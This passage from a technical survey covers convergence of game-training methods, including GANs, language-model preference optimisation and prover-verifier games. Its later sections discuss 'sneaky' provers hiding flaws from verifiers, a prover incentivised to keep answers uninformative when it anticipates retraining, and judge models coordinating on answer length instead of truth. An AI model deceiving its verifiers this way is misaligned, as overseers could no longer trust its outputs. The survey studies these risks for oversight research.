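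- Σ γₜηₜ is infinite, so that the inward pull never runs out.
- Σ ηₜ² is finite, so that the noise from the real steps does.
- Σ γₜ²ηₜ is finite, which limits the noise that enters through the trial steps.

Ordinary EG sets γₜ = ηₜ, so the first two conditions cannot both hold. With suitable schedules, the last iterate converges with probability 1 in any smooth game that satisfies the first inequality in Popov's proof. This includes every smooth, unconstrained convex-concave game that has an equilibrium.

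The rate depends on the game. If the gradient norm grows at least in proportion to the distance from the solutions, the expected squared distance falls as t^(−1/3) when γₜ decays as t^(−1/3) and ηₜ as t^(−2/3). For bilinear games, it falls as 1/t with a constant γ and ηₜ proportional to 1/t. The root-mean-square distance in bilinear games therefore falls as 1/√t, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps.

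### Removing the noise from the gradients

Larger batches reduce the noise directly. Chavdarova and colleagues cite a result in which an eightfold increase in batch size improved a GAN's inception score on ImageNet by 46%, and contrast it with the marginal effect of larger batches in ordinary training. Convergence theorems exist for batches that keep growing, but Chavdarova and colleagues consider such batches too computationally demanding for GANs.

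Their alternative, stochastic variance-reduced extragradient (SVRE), works as follows:

1. Save a snapshot of both players' weights and compute the exact gradient there, using the whole dataset.
2. At each later step, compute the mini-batch gradient at the current weights and again at the snapshot.
3. Use the current mini-batch gradient, minus the snapshot's mini-batch gradient, plus the snapshot's exact gradient.
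4. Take a new snapshot after about one pass over the data.

Step 3 gives the right gradient on average. Its error depends on how far the players have moved since the snapshot, so it vanishes as the players and the snapshot approach the equilibrium. If one example adds a constant to the gradient, that constant appears in both mini-batch gradients and cancels.

Chavdarova and colleagues proved that SVRE's last iterate converges exponentially fast when the game is strongly monotone (the vector-field version of strongly convex-concave) and its gradients meet some further regularity conditions. They also compared methods on a bilinear game with 100 examples and 100 variables per player, which their theorem doesn't cover, and only SVRE and its variants converged. Each pass over the data takes about five times as much computation as with ordinary stochastic gradients. SVRE also assumes a finite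 dataset, whereas a GAN generator keeps drawing new random inputs and a prover keeps writing new answers.

### Averaging returns

EG was supposed to make averaging unnecessary, but averaging is an effective remedy for the noise that EG leaves behind. On f = xy, each real step changes x by −η times the sum of the trial value of y and the noise. Adding up K steps and rearranging gives

mean of trial y = (x at the start − x at the end)/(ηK) − mean of the noise.

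The players stay within a bounded distance on average, so the first term shrinks as 1/K. The mean of the noise shrinks as σ/√K. In the inspection example with 100 rounds per step and an effective step size of 0.1, the average p after 10,000 steps is typically within about 0.0005 of 1/2, compared with 0.05 for the last p.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games*, proved a bound of this kind for bilinear games in which both the payoff matrix and the added noise are random. They used same-sample EG with a constant step size and no limits on the strategies. Up to constants that depend on the game, the expected squared distance of the average after K steps is at most

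(starting distance)²/K² + σ²/K.

The σ²/K term is the best possible up to a constant factor. The last iterate provably approaches a fixed neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and decaying step sizes can't guarantee that it gets any closer. In simulations with 100 variables per player, the last iterate stalled at about the same distance from the equilibrium for step sizes from 0.0025 to 0.01.

They then added restarts, in which both players jump at scheduled times to their average since the last restart and begin a new average from there. On f = xy without noise and with η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 62 steps. After one turn, the last iterate of EG is at 73% of its starting distance from the equilibrium, while the average is at 4%. Restarting from that average for another turn brings the players to about 0.2% after 124 steps, while plain EG needs about 460 steps to reach 10%.

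The gain is smaller in a game with many variables, because its cycles have different lengths. When the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, restarts reduce the number of steps needed from roughly proportional to the condition number to roughly proportional to its square root. The restart schedule depends on the smallest singular value of the payoff matrix, which someone training neural networks won't know. In simulations by Li and colleagues, averaging converged faster than the two-step-size method of Hsieh and colleagues, with or without restarts.

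For a game over probabilities, this means the trainer can deploy the average and ignore the last iterate. For neural networks, the trainer again has to choose between averaging the strategies and averaging the weights. The method with two step sizes avoids that choice, but its real steps become very small late in training.

### When the game changes during training

A prover-verifier game may change as the trainer adds new questions or adjusts the reward. In *Classic but Everlasting*, Chen and Yu (2025) asked whether EG and OGDA still converge with a constant step size when the game at step t is a fixed monotone game plus a perturbation that fades over time. Monotone games include convex-concave games and some games with more than two players.

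Let Gₜ be the largest change that the perturbation makes to the players' gradients at step t. If the strategies are bounded and the sum of all Gₜ is finite, the duality gap of the last iterate after T steps is at most of the order of the largest of three quantities:

- 1/√T, the rate for a game that doesn't change
- the square root of the sum of Gₜ from step T/2 onwards
- G_T, the perturbation at the last step

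If Gₜ shrinks as 1/t², the rate stays at 1/√T. If it shrinks as t^(−1.5), the second quantity dominates and the bound becomes T^(−1/4). If it shrinks as 1/t, the sum of the Gₜ is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. The proof adapts the result that the tangent residual never increases under EG. In a changing game, the squared residual can rise at each step by at most a multiple of Gₜ, so a finite sum limits the total increase. Chen and Yu also cover some games with unbounded strategies, if the perturbation vanishes at the equilibrium.

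The theorem doesn't cover drift that never stops. For f = xy with an equilibrium that moves in a straight line by a distance δ per step, EG follows the equilibrium at a distance of about δ/η. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the players trail by about 0.001, and a larger η would shrink this gap.

Repeating changes can be much worse. Suppose the equilibrium moves around a small circle in the same direction as the players and takes the same 62 steps per turn. Its motion then reinforces theirs. At η = 0.1, the players end up circling at about 20 times the equilibrium's radius, so if that radius is 0.01, they stay about 0.2 away. Cycling through groups of questions in a fixed order could conceivably cause this, and shuffling the questions would make it less likely.

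### Non-convex losses

In ordinary training, gradient descent with small enough steps lowers the loss, so it can't cycle, even if the loss is non-convex. Min-max training has no single loss that both players lower, so it can cycle. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* also points out that the game between two networks may have no pure-strategy equilibrium. Even when one exists, finding it is at least as hard as minimising a general non-convex function, because that is the special case where f doesn't depend on y.

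The following game shows two ways in which training can go wrong:

f(x, y) = xy − ε(x²/2 − x⁴/4) + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with 0 < ε < 1.

The gradients are both zero only at (0, 0), which is not an equilibrium. If y stays at 0, the minimiser gains by moving to x = ±1, and the maximiser likewise gains by moving to y = ±1. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. Let ε = 0.1 and suppose both players use EG.

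- **Small steps.** At η = 0.01, players that start close to (0, 0) move outwards and players that start far away move inwards. Both end up circling at a distance of about 1.1. Unlike the circles of GDA on xy, this cycle attracts players from different starting points.
- **Large steps.** At η = 0.3, EG's inward pull is stronger than the outward push, and players that start nearby converge to (0, 0). The gradients vanish and training appears to have succeeded, although each player could still improve its payoff by 0.025 by moving alone.

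By symmetry, the cycle also averages to (0, 0), so averaging the players' numbers doesn't solve the game either. The solution is a mixture in which each player picks 1 or −1 with equal probability. If x and y were network weights, weight averaging would give 0 for each, which is worse than either 1 or −1 for a player whose opponent uses the mixture.

Such outcomes also occur beyond toy examples. Li and colleagues note that GDA often runs into limit cycles or stable points that are not equilibria. Methods that use curvature to avoid these points usually invert a large matrix of second derivatives at each step, which takes a lot of computation.

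### What still holds near a solution

Some guarantees still hold if training starts close enough to a good solution. Hsieh and colleagues assume that the first inequality in Popov's proof holds near the solution, that the Jacobian of the gradients there is invertible, and that the noise is not too heavy-tailed. Their method, which uses two step sizes, then stays near the solution with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided it starts near enough. On the runs that stay near, the expected squared distance to the solution falls as t^(−1/3). The theorem covers purely rotational games, where GDA fails, but it is hard to check whether a network's starting weights are close enough.

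Using different learning rates for the two players can also produce local convergence. Consider

f(x, y) = −0.1x² + xy − 0.05y².

In this game, the minimiser's own curvature pushes it away from (0, 0), while the maximiser's curvature pulls inwards. A higher learning rate for the maximiser gives that pull more weight, and GDA can converge only if the maximiser's rate is more than twice the minimiser's. With equal learning rates, GDA diverges for every step size. If the maximiser's rate is four times the minimiser's, GDA converges when the minimiser's step size is below about 0.05. On xy, no ratio makes GDA converge because neither player has curvature.

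The point (0, 0) is a weaker kind of solution than an equilibrium. If y stays at 0, the minimiser can lower the payoff by moving x away from 0. If the maximiser instead plays its best reply to each x, y = 10x, the payoff becomes 4.9x² and the minimiser does best at x = 0. Unequal learning rates therefore favour solutions in which the slow player has taken the fast player's response into account.

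### Experiments on GANs

The main early tests of these methods on neural networks used image GANs. *A Variational Inequality Perspective* reported in 2018 that its techniques improved the inception score and FID on CIFAR-10 by 4–6% over a strong earlier result. The techniques included averaging, which improved results on its own with a residual network, so the 4–6% figure alone doesn't show how much the extragradient step contributed.

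Chavdarova and colleagues compared the methods more directly in 2019, using residual networks on two sets of small colour images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives each method's best (lowest) FID.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating GDA with Adam | 21.70 | 5.66 |
| EG with Adam | 18.65 | 5.14 |
| SVRE | 23.56 | 4.81 |
| SVRE, started from the best EG checkpoint | 16.77 | 4.88 |

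EG with Adam beat alternating GDA on both datasets when judged by its best iterates, but its last iterates were worse because training eventually collapsed in every run with these networks. Even the best-iterate results required Chavdarova and colleagues to use a learning-rate schedule and five discriminator updates for each generator update. SVRE never collapsed, used one update of each network and didn't need Adam, but it took longer to converge and did worse than alternating GDA on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 result came from running EG first and switching to SVRE before the collapse.

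When the final model matters, the absence of collapses is arguably more important than the differences in FID. However, FID measures image quality rather than distance from equilibrium, and Chavdarova and colleagues state that their convergence theory doesn't apply to GANs. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, all the methods finished with similar scores.

Mishchenko and colleagues found less favourable results for EG. When they trained a GAN on a toy mixture of four Gaussians, same-sample EG and plain GDA behaved almost identically, though they warned that this test was unstable and its results should be taken "with a grain of salt". On larger image datasets, EG without Adam did not perform especially well, so they added Adam's adaptive step sizes. They concluded that their version of EG may need fewer passes over the data, but that the extra computation in each step reduces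 this advantage.

They also examined ordinary non-convex minimisation, which has no opponent and so no rotation to correct. EG's guarantee there has the same form as that of stochastic gradient descent, and the two methods performed similarly in a test with an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. EG is therefore unlikely to help much in a neural game unless rotation between the players is limiting training, which would also explain why its benefit varied so much across these GAN experiments.

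## Do these methods help when the players are large neural policies or language models?

The GAN experiments do not answer this question, because image quality does not measure how hard the final network is to exploit. Some games with hidden information are large enough to need neural networks but small enough for a program to compute exploitability exactly. No such computation exists for language models, and researchers compare them by win rates instead.

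### Neural policies in games with exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven deep-learning algorithms on five games: a version of Liar's Dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. The games contain between 6 and 27 million distinct decision situations, and computing a strategy's exploitability takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

| Algorithm | Idea | Strategy covered by the guarantee for exact updates |
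|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Train best responses to the average of past strategies | Average |
| PSRO | Train best responses to an equilibrium mixture of past strategies | Mixture |
| ESCHER | Neural counterfactual regret minimisation | Average |
| R-NaD | Regularised Nash dynamics | Last iterate |
| MMD | Magnetic mirror descent | Last iterate, for the regularised game |
| PPO, PPG | Standard policy-gradient methods | None |

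For each game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter settings with three seeds each, training for 10 million steps. They then reran each of the five best settings with ten new seeds, so that a lucky seed in the first stage couldn't decide the result. The two stages took 7,000 runs in total.

MMD, PPO and PPG had the lowest exploitability, with roughly similar results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did well only on some seeds in Dark Hex. The equilibrium value of that game is 1, the highest possible payoff, so the first player has a fixed plan that always wins. An algorithm can therefore solve Dark Hex without learning to randomise, which may explain PSRO's occasional success.

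PPO usually did better than R-NaD, even though R-NaD has a last-iterate convergence proof in its exact form and PPO has none. Rudolph and colleagues point instead to two features that MMD, PPO and PPG share, an entropy bonus that rewards randomness and a limit on the size of each update. The entropy bonus acts much like a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform strategy, so it adds the curvature that plain self-play lacks. The team started all three methods from the entropy setting that had worked for MMD, which is higher than usual in single-player problems. They suspect that earlier studies underestimated PPO because they used too small a bonus.

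The final networks of regularised methods can thus be less exploitable than those of averaging-based methods after the same amount of training. The evidence covers only five games, four of them similar, and one method from each averaging-based family. In preliminary runs, every algorithm seemed to keep improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking might change with longer training.

### Games between answers

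Language-model training usually fits a reward model that gives each answer a single score. This assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, show how a population can violate this even if every individual is consistent. Suppose the annotators fall into three groups:

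- 40% rank the answers A, B, C
- 35% rank them B, C, A
- 25% rank them C, A, B

Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Every answer loses to another, so no single score per answer can represent these preferences.

A preference game does not use the scores. Two models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that its answer wins. At equilibrium in this example, a model answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and any rival then wins half of the comparisons. A model's exploitability is 1/2 minus its lowest win rate against any rival. A model that always answers A has an exploitability of 0.1, because a rival that always answers C beats it 60% of the time.

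If such a model trains against itself, it cycles from A to C to B and back to A, like the verifier in the inspection example. The average over training can still be at the equilibrium, but deploying that average would mean storing many past models, as with the mixture of verifiers. Three recent methods therefore try to bring a single final model to the equilibrium.

### What the theorems cover

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies magnetic mirror descent to language models. It uses the update given earlier for probabilities, where q(y) is now the probability that answer y beats the opponent's answer, ρ is a reference model and α is the strength of the penalty towards it. The current policy periodically becomes the new reference. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but they give no convergence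 rate for that game. The theorem assumes that both players update at the same time and make exact updates directly to the probabilities.

The implementation doesn't meet the second condition. To save memory, Wang and colleagues freeze the opponent together with the reference and replace both at the end of each round. Within a round, q is then constant, and exact updates that start from π = ρ always produce

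π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(c · q(y))

for some c between 0 and 1/α. This is one step of multiplicative weights (MWU), which moves away from equilibria that use every answer.

Suppose the three annotator groups are equally large, so that the equilibrium is uniform, and let α = 0.1. With long rounds and a frozen opponent, each round multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by about 1.39. If both players moved, as the theorem requires, each round would divide the distance by the same factor. The difference matters only when preferences are circular, because both versions approach an answer that beats all others if there is one. The difference may also be hard to see in practice, since the experiments had only three or four rounds.

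**Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO).** Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use a trial step and a real step, as in extragradient. The theory gives each possible answer its own number θ(y), with the probability of y proportional to e^θ(y). A penalty of strength β pulls towards a fixed reference θ_ref:

θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηq
θ_new = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηq′

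Here q contains the answers' win rates against the current model and q′ their win rates against the trial model θ′. If the estimates of the win rates contain noise of variance σ², the expected KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium after T steps is at most

(1 − ηβ)^T · (starting divergence) + 4σ² ln(3n)/β,

where n is the number of possible answers. This is a guarantee for the last iterate, and Zhou and colleagues also extend it to the original game if the updates are exact. They do this by making β small enough for a target accuracy chosen in advance, with a uniform reference.

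The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1). With n = 1,000 possible answers and β = 0.01, the first term of the bound takes about 460,000 steps to shrink to a tenth of its initial value. A language model has far more possible answers, so the theorem can't explain progress within a realistic training run.

Each half-step of EGPO needs only a single gradient of a squared-error loss, whereas many competing methods must approximately solve an inner optimisation problem at every update. For the half-step to equal this gradient, pairs of answers must be drawn uniformly from all possible answers. Most random strings of words are meaningless, so Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current model at a high temperature, which makes unusual answers more likely. The language-model version therefore only approximates the update in the theorem.

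**Nash Prox.** *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to neural networks, because its theorems cover policies that depend on shared weights. The starting point is plain self-play, in which the model writes two answers, a judge picks the winner, and a gradient step makes the winner more likely. With a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, the last iterate converges if the penalty is strong enough. Adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model gives an approximate proximal point method, and the first penalty no longer needs a minimum strength.

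These theorems mainly require that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the policy, and that the gradient is close to zero only when the policy is close to its best regularised reply. The second condition, a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, rules out poor weight settings where training could get stuck. Tiapkin and colleagues verify the conditions for softmax tables and a restricted class of other policies, which doesn't include deep networks in general.

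The batches must also grow during training, because the best reply changes as the model changes. When answers depend on a prompt, the general bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the target exploitability in the regularised game. Reducing ε tenfold could therefore take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

Nash Prox is the practical version. Its second penalty, of strength β_target, pulls the current model towards a target model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the current weights. The current model is the one deployed, and the average is used only in the penalty.

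### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on prompts about safety. They used a public cost model, which gives safer answers lower scores, and asked GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost, HH-Harmless prompts | GPT-4o prefers it to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
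| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% |

Self-play clearly helped make the model safer, but its scores were still improving quickly in the last round, so they don't show that it had converged. In a second experiment, four rounds on Llama-3-8B raised the average over six general benchmarks only from 33.16 to 33.95, and one of the six scores fell.

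A high win rate against the starting model doesn't imply low exploitability. In the annotator example, a model that always answers C beats one that always answers A, but B beats C 75% of the time. Comparisons with several rivals are more informative, because a model's lowest win rate gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

Zhou and colleagues provide such comparisons for models trained from Gemma-2-2B on PKU-SafeRLHF. The judge that defines the game is a second fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The table gives ranges over two checkpoints per method. Mirror descent here is an online version of identity preference optimisation (Online IPO), and Nash-MD is an earlier method with a last-iterate guarantee for the regularised game.

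| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Lowest win rate against another method's model |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | 50.6–52.1% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 46.9–47.9% |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 44.0–44.6% |
| Mirror descent, with only an average guarantee | 71.8–72.8% | 42.1–42.6% |
| Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD | 55.1–55.2% | 25.8–26.2% |

Mirror descent therefore has an exploitability of at least 7.4 percentage points in the judge's game, and MPO has an exploitability of at least 2.1 points. None of the tested rivals beat EGPO, but no one trained them to, so its exploitability could still be large.

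Zhou and colleagues describe the judge's preferences as non-transitive because MPO does worse than Nash-MD against the starting model but beats Nash-MD directly. This conflicts with a single score per model, but the majority winners in their full table don't form a cycle. They give a consistent order, from best to worst, of EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent and the starting model. Preferences between individual answers may still form cycles, but nothing in the table suggests that training followed one.

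Checkpoint selection also makes the experiment weaker evidence about last-iterate convergence. Each method ran for ten epochs, and the comparison used the two checkpoints from each that did best against the starting model. For EGPO these came from epochs 5 and 8, so the experiment tested good iterates chosen after training rather than the final one.

Tiapkin and colleagues measured exploitability directly, including the penalty term, in a synthetic game. A neural network chose from a fixed list of actions, and the preferences between actions depended on a random context and could be circular. Nash Prox did best on average over 25 seeds. EGPO's trial step wasn't enough to stabilise the network, and the exploitability of all the other methods rose at times during training. Online DPO, which is designed for preferences that follow a single score, diverged.

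They then trained Gemma-3-4B models and had a separate 27-billion-parameter model judge the answers. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the existing implementations would have needed roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

Online DPO diverged in the synthetic game but beat Online IPO in the language-model test, winning 52.8% of comparisons. A plausible reason is that preferences between these answers were close to transitive. If so, a method could score well by finding good answers, and failing in circular games would hardly lower its score.

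### Convergence or stronger regularisation?

When a method with a last-iterate theorem wins, the win could come from the penalty it adds. Tiapkin and colleagues say that the main difference between Nash Prox and Online IPO is the extra regularisation towards the target model. In their synthetic game, this second penalty was ten times as strong as the first, β. For a given comparison, the loss pushes the difference in log-probability drift between winner and loser towards a value inversely proportional to the total penalty, so the second penalty makes that value 11 times smaller than β alone would. Limiting the difference in this way could improve a noisy training run even if it has no rotation.

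Regularisation can also help a method without a last-iterate guarantee produce a good final model. In Zhou and colleagues' exact simulations, mirror descent performed about as well as EGPO when β was large, and EGPO's advantage was greatest at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty they show. Similarly, gradient descent-ascent on xy needs no trial step once enough curvature is added.

MPO's ablation is ambiguous for a different reason. Training with a moving reference beat training with a fixed one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to convergence to the original equilibrium instead of a shifted one. But a fixed reference also keeps the model close to its starting point, and the model scores higher by giving much safer answers than the starting model. A moving reference would therefore probably win even if each prompt had a single best answer and the players never cycled.

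In the method of Pásztor and colleagues, a Leader answers first and a Follower sees the answer and tries to improve it. The convergence guarantee covers only the averaged policies. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with one trained by Nash-MD-PG. On first answers alone, the Leader won 50.3% of the comparisons, and the two models beat the starting model 73.4% and 72.1% of the time. Nash-MD-PG's last-iterate guarantee made no visible difference in this test. Nash-MD-PG also did far better here than in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where it beat its starting model only 55% of the time. The models and data differ, but tuning could easily matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

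An experiment that could separate the two explanations would need a preference function with known cycles, the same total penalty for every method, and a new rival trained against each frozen final model. The synthetic game of Tiapkin and colleagues comes closest because it measures the regularised best response, but Nash Prox has the stronger total penalty there too.

### A last-iterate claim for models that judge

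The methods above train models that write answers. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim last-iterate convergence for models that judge answers. Several language models, called discriminators, each report whether an answer is correct. Their rewards depend only on how their reports relate to one another, so computing them requires no ground truth.

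To compute the payment for each pair of discriminators, the method splits a batch of answers into two halves. For each half, a 2 × 2 table counts how often the pair reported correct–correct, correct–incorrect, and so on. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. Suppose each half has four answers, and the pair agrees on all of them, accepting two and rejecting two. Each determinant is 2 × 2 = 4, so the payment is 16. If one discriminator calls everything correct, both determinants are zero and so is the payment, which is an improvement on rewarding agreement alone.

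The theorem states that if the discriminators update by mirror descent with a suitably decaying learning rate, their strategies converge to the unique equilibrium, which is truthful. Its assumptions don't fit the payment. Let a be the probability that a discriminator rejects an answer it believes to be correct, and b the probability that it accepts one it believes to be wrong. If it treats all answers in a batch alike, as Chen and colleagues assume, its expected payment from a peer with probabilities a′ and b′ is proportional to

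(1 − a − b)² · (1 − a′ − b′)².

This game has more than one equilibrium. Honest reporting (a = b = 0) is one, and reversing every report (a = b = 1) is another that earns exactly as much. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their proof of truthfulness that honesty is optimal only up to this relabelling. It is also an equilibrium for all the discriminators to call everything correct, because no player can gain by deviating alone.

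The expression is also convex in a and b, while the regret theorem in the same work assumes that each payoff is concave near honest reporting. The convergence proof asserts that all the players' gradients taken together are strictly monotone, but the supporting lemma shows only that a single concave function has a monotone gradient. In f = xy, each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, and therefore concave, yet gradient descent-ascent circles instead of converging.

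A weaker claim does hold. Gradient steps reduce both a and b whenever a + b is below 1 and at least one peer's reports are informative, so discriminators that start out mostly honest become more honest. But both members of a pair receive the same payment, so the discriminators are in effect doing gradient ascent on one shared function. Nothing in this game makes them rotate, so its convergence is no evidence that a verifier would converge against an opponent.

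"Truthful" here means only that a discriminator reports its own judgement. The theory assumes that each report depends only on that judgement and that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth. Actual language models could coordinate on something easier to see, such as answer length. If they agree perfectly about length, they can earn 16 per batch in the example above, whereas honest discriminators that disagree on one answer in each half would earn 4.

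The experiments used three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each. Training consisted of ten updates on batches of eight questions, which changed the reporting probabilities without fine-tuning the models. The learning rate was constant, although the theorem requires a decaying one. The majority vote scored 70.7% on the MMLU knowledge benchmark, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative, and 87.0% on the harder ARC science questions, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

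Accuracy doesn't measure how close the discriminators are to an equilibrium, and it can rise simply because weaker models move towards the majority. On the harder ARC questions, the three models scored 57%, 60% and 83% on their own, and after the updates all three scored between 85% and 86.2%.

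## What does this imply for a verifier taken from the final training round?

Plain gradient training circles in the inspection example because the prover can exploit any fixed choice of where the verifier looks. Some verification tasks have a single verifier that no prover can fool. In those tasks, the equilibrium needs no randomising, and the last set of weights can be that verifier.

### When one verifier is enough

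Anil and colleagues use two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. A verifier with both properties cannot do better by changing, and neither can a prover that sends it correct proofs.

One of their test tasks has such a verifier. Each 10 × 10 image contains a red or blue plus sign, and the prover always argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can see only part of the image, but the prover's message can tell it where to look. A verifier that looks there and accepts only if it sees a blue plus is complete and sound.

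In the inspection example, the verifier has to find something that the prover wants to hide, and no message from the prover helps. If the verifier can't search everywhere, any fixed search pattern has a blind spot. This problem doesn't arise when correct answers come with evidence that the verifier can check in full, because the burden of proof is then on the prover and the verifier can reject any answer without such evidence.

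Which case applies may depend on the size of the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers of several sizes on grade-school maths, measuring size by pretraining compute. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers. They suspect verification may be impossible for such a small model, though they can't rule out badly chosen hyperparameters. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of their attacks found an exploit after the initial round within 8,000 training steps.

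Anil and colleagues also proved that gradient descent finds the good verifier in a toy game. The prover receives a bit x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and is trained to make the verifier answer 1, whatever x is. It can send "1" only if x = 1 and "0" only if x = 0, but it can always send a blank. The verifier receives only the message. Let a be the probability that the prover sends "1" when x = 1, and b the probability that it sends "0" when x = 0. The verifier's loss includes label smoothing of strength λ, which keeps its output probabilities away from 0 and 1.

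The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so it always plays its best response to the current prover. Its probability of answering 1 is then

- (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) after "1"
- λ/(1 + 2λ) after "0"
- [1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)] / [(2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ)] after a blank.

With λ = 0.05 and a = b = 0.5, these probabilities are 95%, 5% and 50%. A prover that sees x = 1 does better by sending "1", so a rises. Blanks then come increasingly from provers that see x = 0, and they convince the verifier less often. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a blank convinces it only 15% of the time. At a = 1, a blank works no better than "0", so a prover that sees x = 0 gains nothing by sending one.

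The prover's incentive to send "1" never changes sign, so the players don't circle. In the inspection example, by contrast, the prover's preference between A and B reverses whenever p crosses 1/2. The theorem also requires the prover to start with a positive probability of sending every available message, because the verifier never learns what "1" means if the prover never sends it.

The result reverses if the prover accounts for how the verifier will react. With λ = 0.05, an honest prover (a = 1, b = 0) has a total loss of 3.14 over the two inputs, because the verifier learns to reject blanks. A prover that always sends a blank has a loss of 1.39, because the verifier can do no better than guess. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent on this objective leads the prover to send only blanks. Standard training avoids the problem because each prover update treats the verifier as fixed.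 A prover that can foresee the verifier's retraining could still have an incentive to keep its answers uninformative.

### Prover and verifier are not pure opponents

Most of the convergence theorems in earlier sections assume a zero-sum game, but the prover and verifier are opponents only when the answer is wrong. Even then, their log losses don't add up to a constant.

The toy game is not convex-concave. In a convex-concave game, any point halfway between two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and that fails here. Suppose the prover always sends a blank and the verifier answers 1 with probability 1/2 whatever it receives. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, although a useless one. The honest protocol is also an equilibrium. Halfway between them, a = 0.5, and the verifier answers 1 with probability 0.73 when it receives "1" and 0.27 when it receives a blank.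 The prover could then gain by raising a.

Popov's theorem therefore doesn't cover this game. Even a method that converges could reach the useless equilibrium. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem because neither player can adopt a protocol alone. To make that outcome less likely, they first trained the prover to solve the task itself, so that its early messages would contain information about the answer.

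The theorems for language models concern a version of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version correspond to complete and sound verification, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proves the same for its game with a separate solver and translator. Both proofs assume the verifier can reach zero loss, as a perfect classifier would, but a verifier much smaller than the prover may not be able to. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

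### How training produces the final verifier

Anil and colleagues trained both networks with alternating Adam updates because earlier work had found that simple alternating updates do about as well as more sophisticated methods in adversarial games. On the toy game, they made five verifier updates for every prover update. On the image task, they started with one update each and increased the prover's updates, up to 15, whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 consecutive steps.

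They chose which verifiers to report based on performance, rather than simply taking the last ones. They stopped the toy run once the verifier had passed their robustness test. On the image task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four random seeds. This is a best iterate, and finding it required running the test on many checkpoints.

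The language-model studies work in rounds. Kirchner and colleagues train a verifier on solutions from a base prover and the provers of earlier rounds, in equal shares. They then train a new prover, in both helpful and sneaky roles, against that verifier. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* also restarts its models, but it weights the data from round i in proportion to 2ⁱ. After rounds 0 to 4, the newest prover supplies 16/31 (52%) of the data and the oldest 1/31 (3%).

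This run lasted eight rounds after the initial one, and by the end the oldest prover's share was 0.2%. The verifier effectively trains against about three opponents, however long the run is. If it stops detecting an error that only the oldest prover made, its training loss hardly changes. Giving all provers equal shares would keep more of the old errors in training, but the verifier would train less on the newest attack.

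Under either weighting, the final verifier is approximately a best response to a fixed collection of past provers. A best response need not be an equilibrium strategy, as the inspection example shows. In the table, the base prover hides 60% of its flaws in A, and each phase runs until the player being trained has found its best response. The verifier trains first in each round, which is the order used by Kirchner and colleagues.

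| Round | Flaws in A, equal shares | Flaws in A, doubling weights | Verifier's best response | Caught in training (equal / doubling) | Caught after the prover responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | Always A | 60% / 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | Always B | 70% / 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 53% | 66% | Always A | 53% / 66% | 0% |
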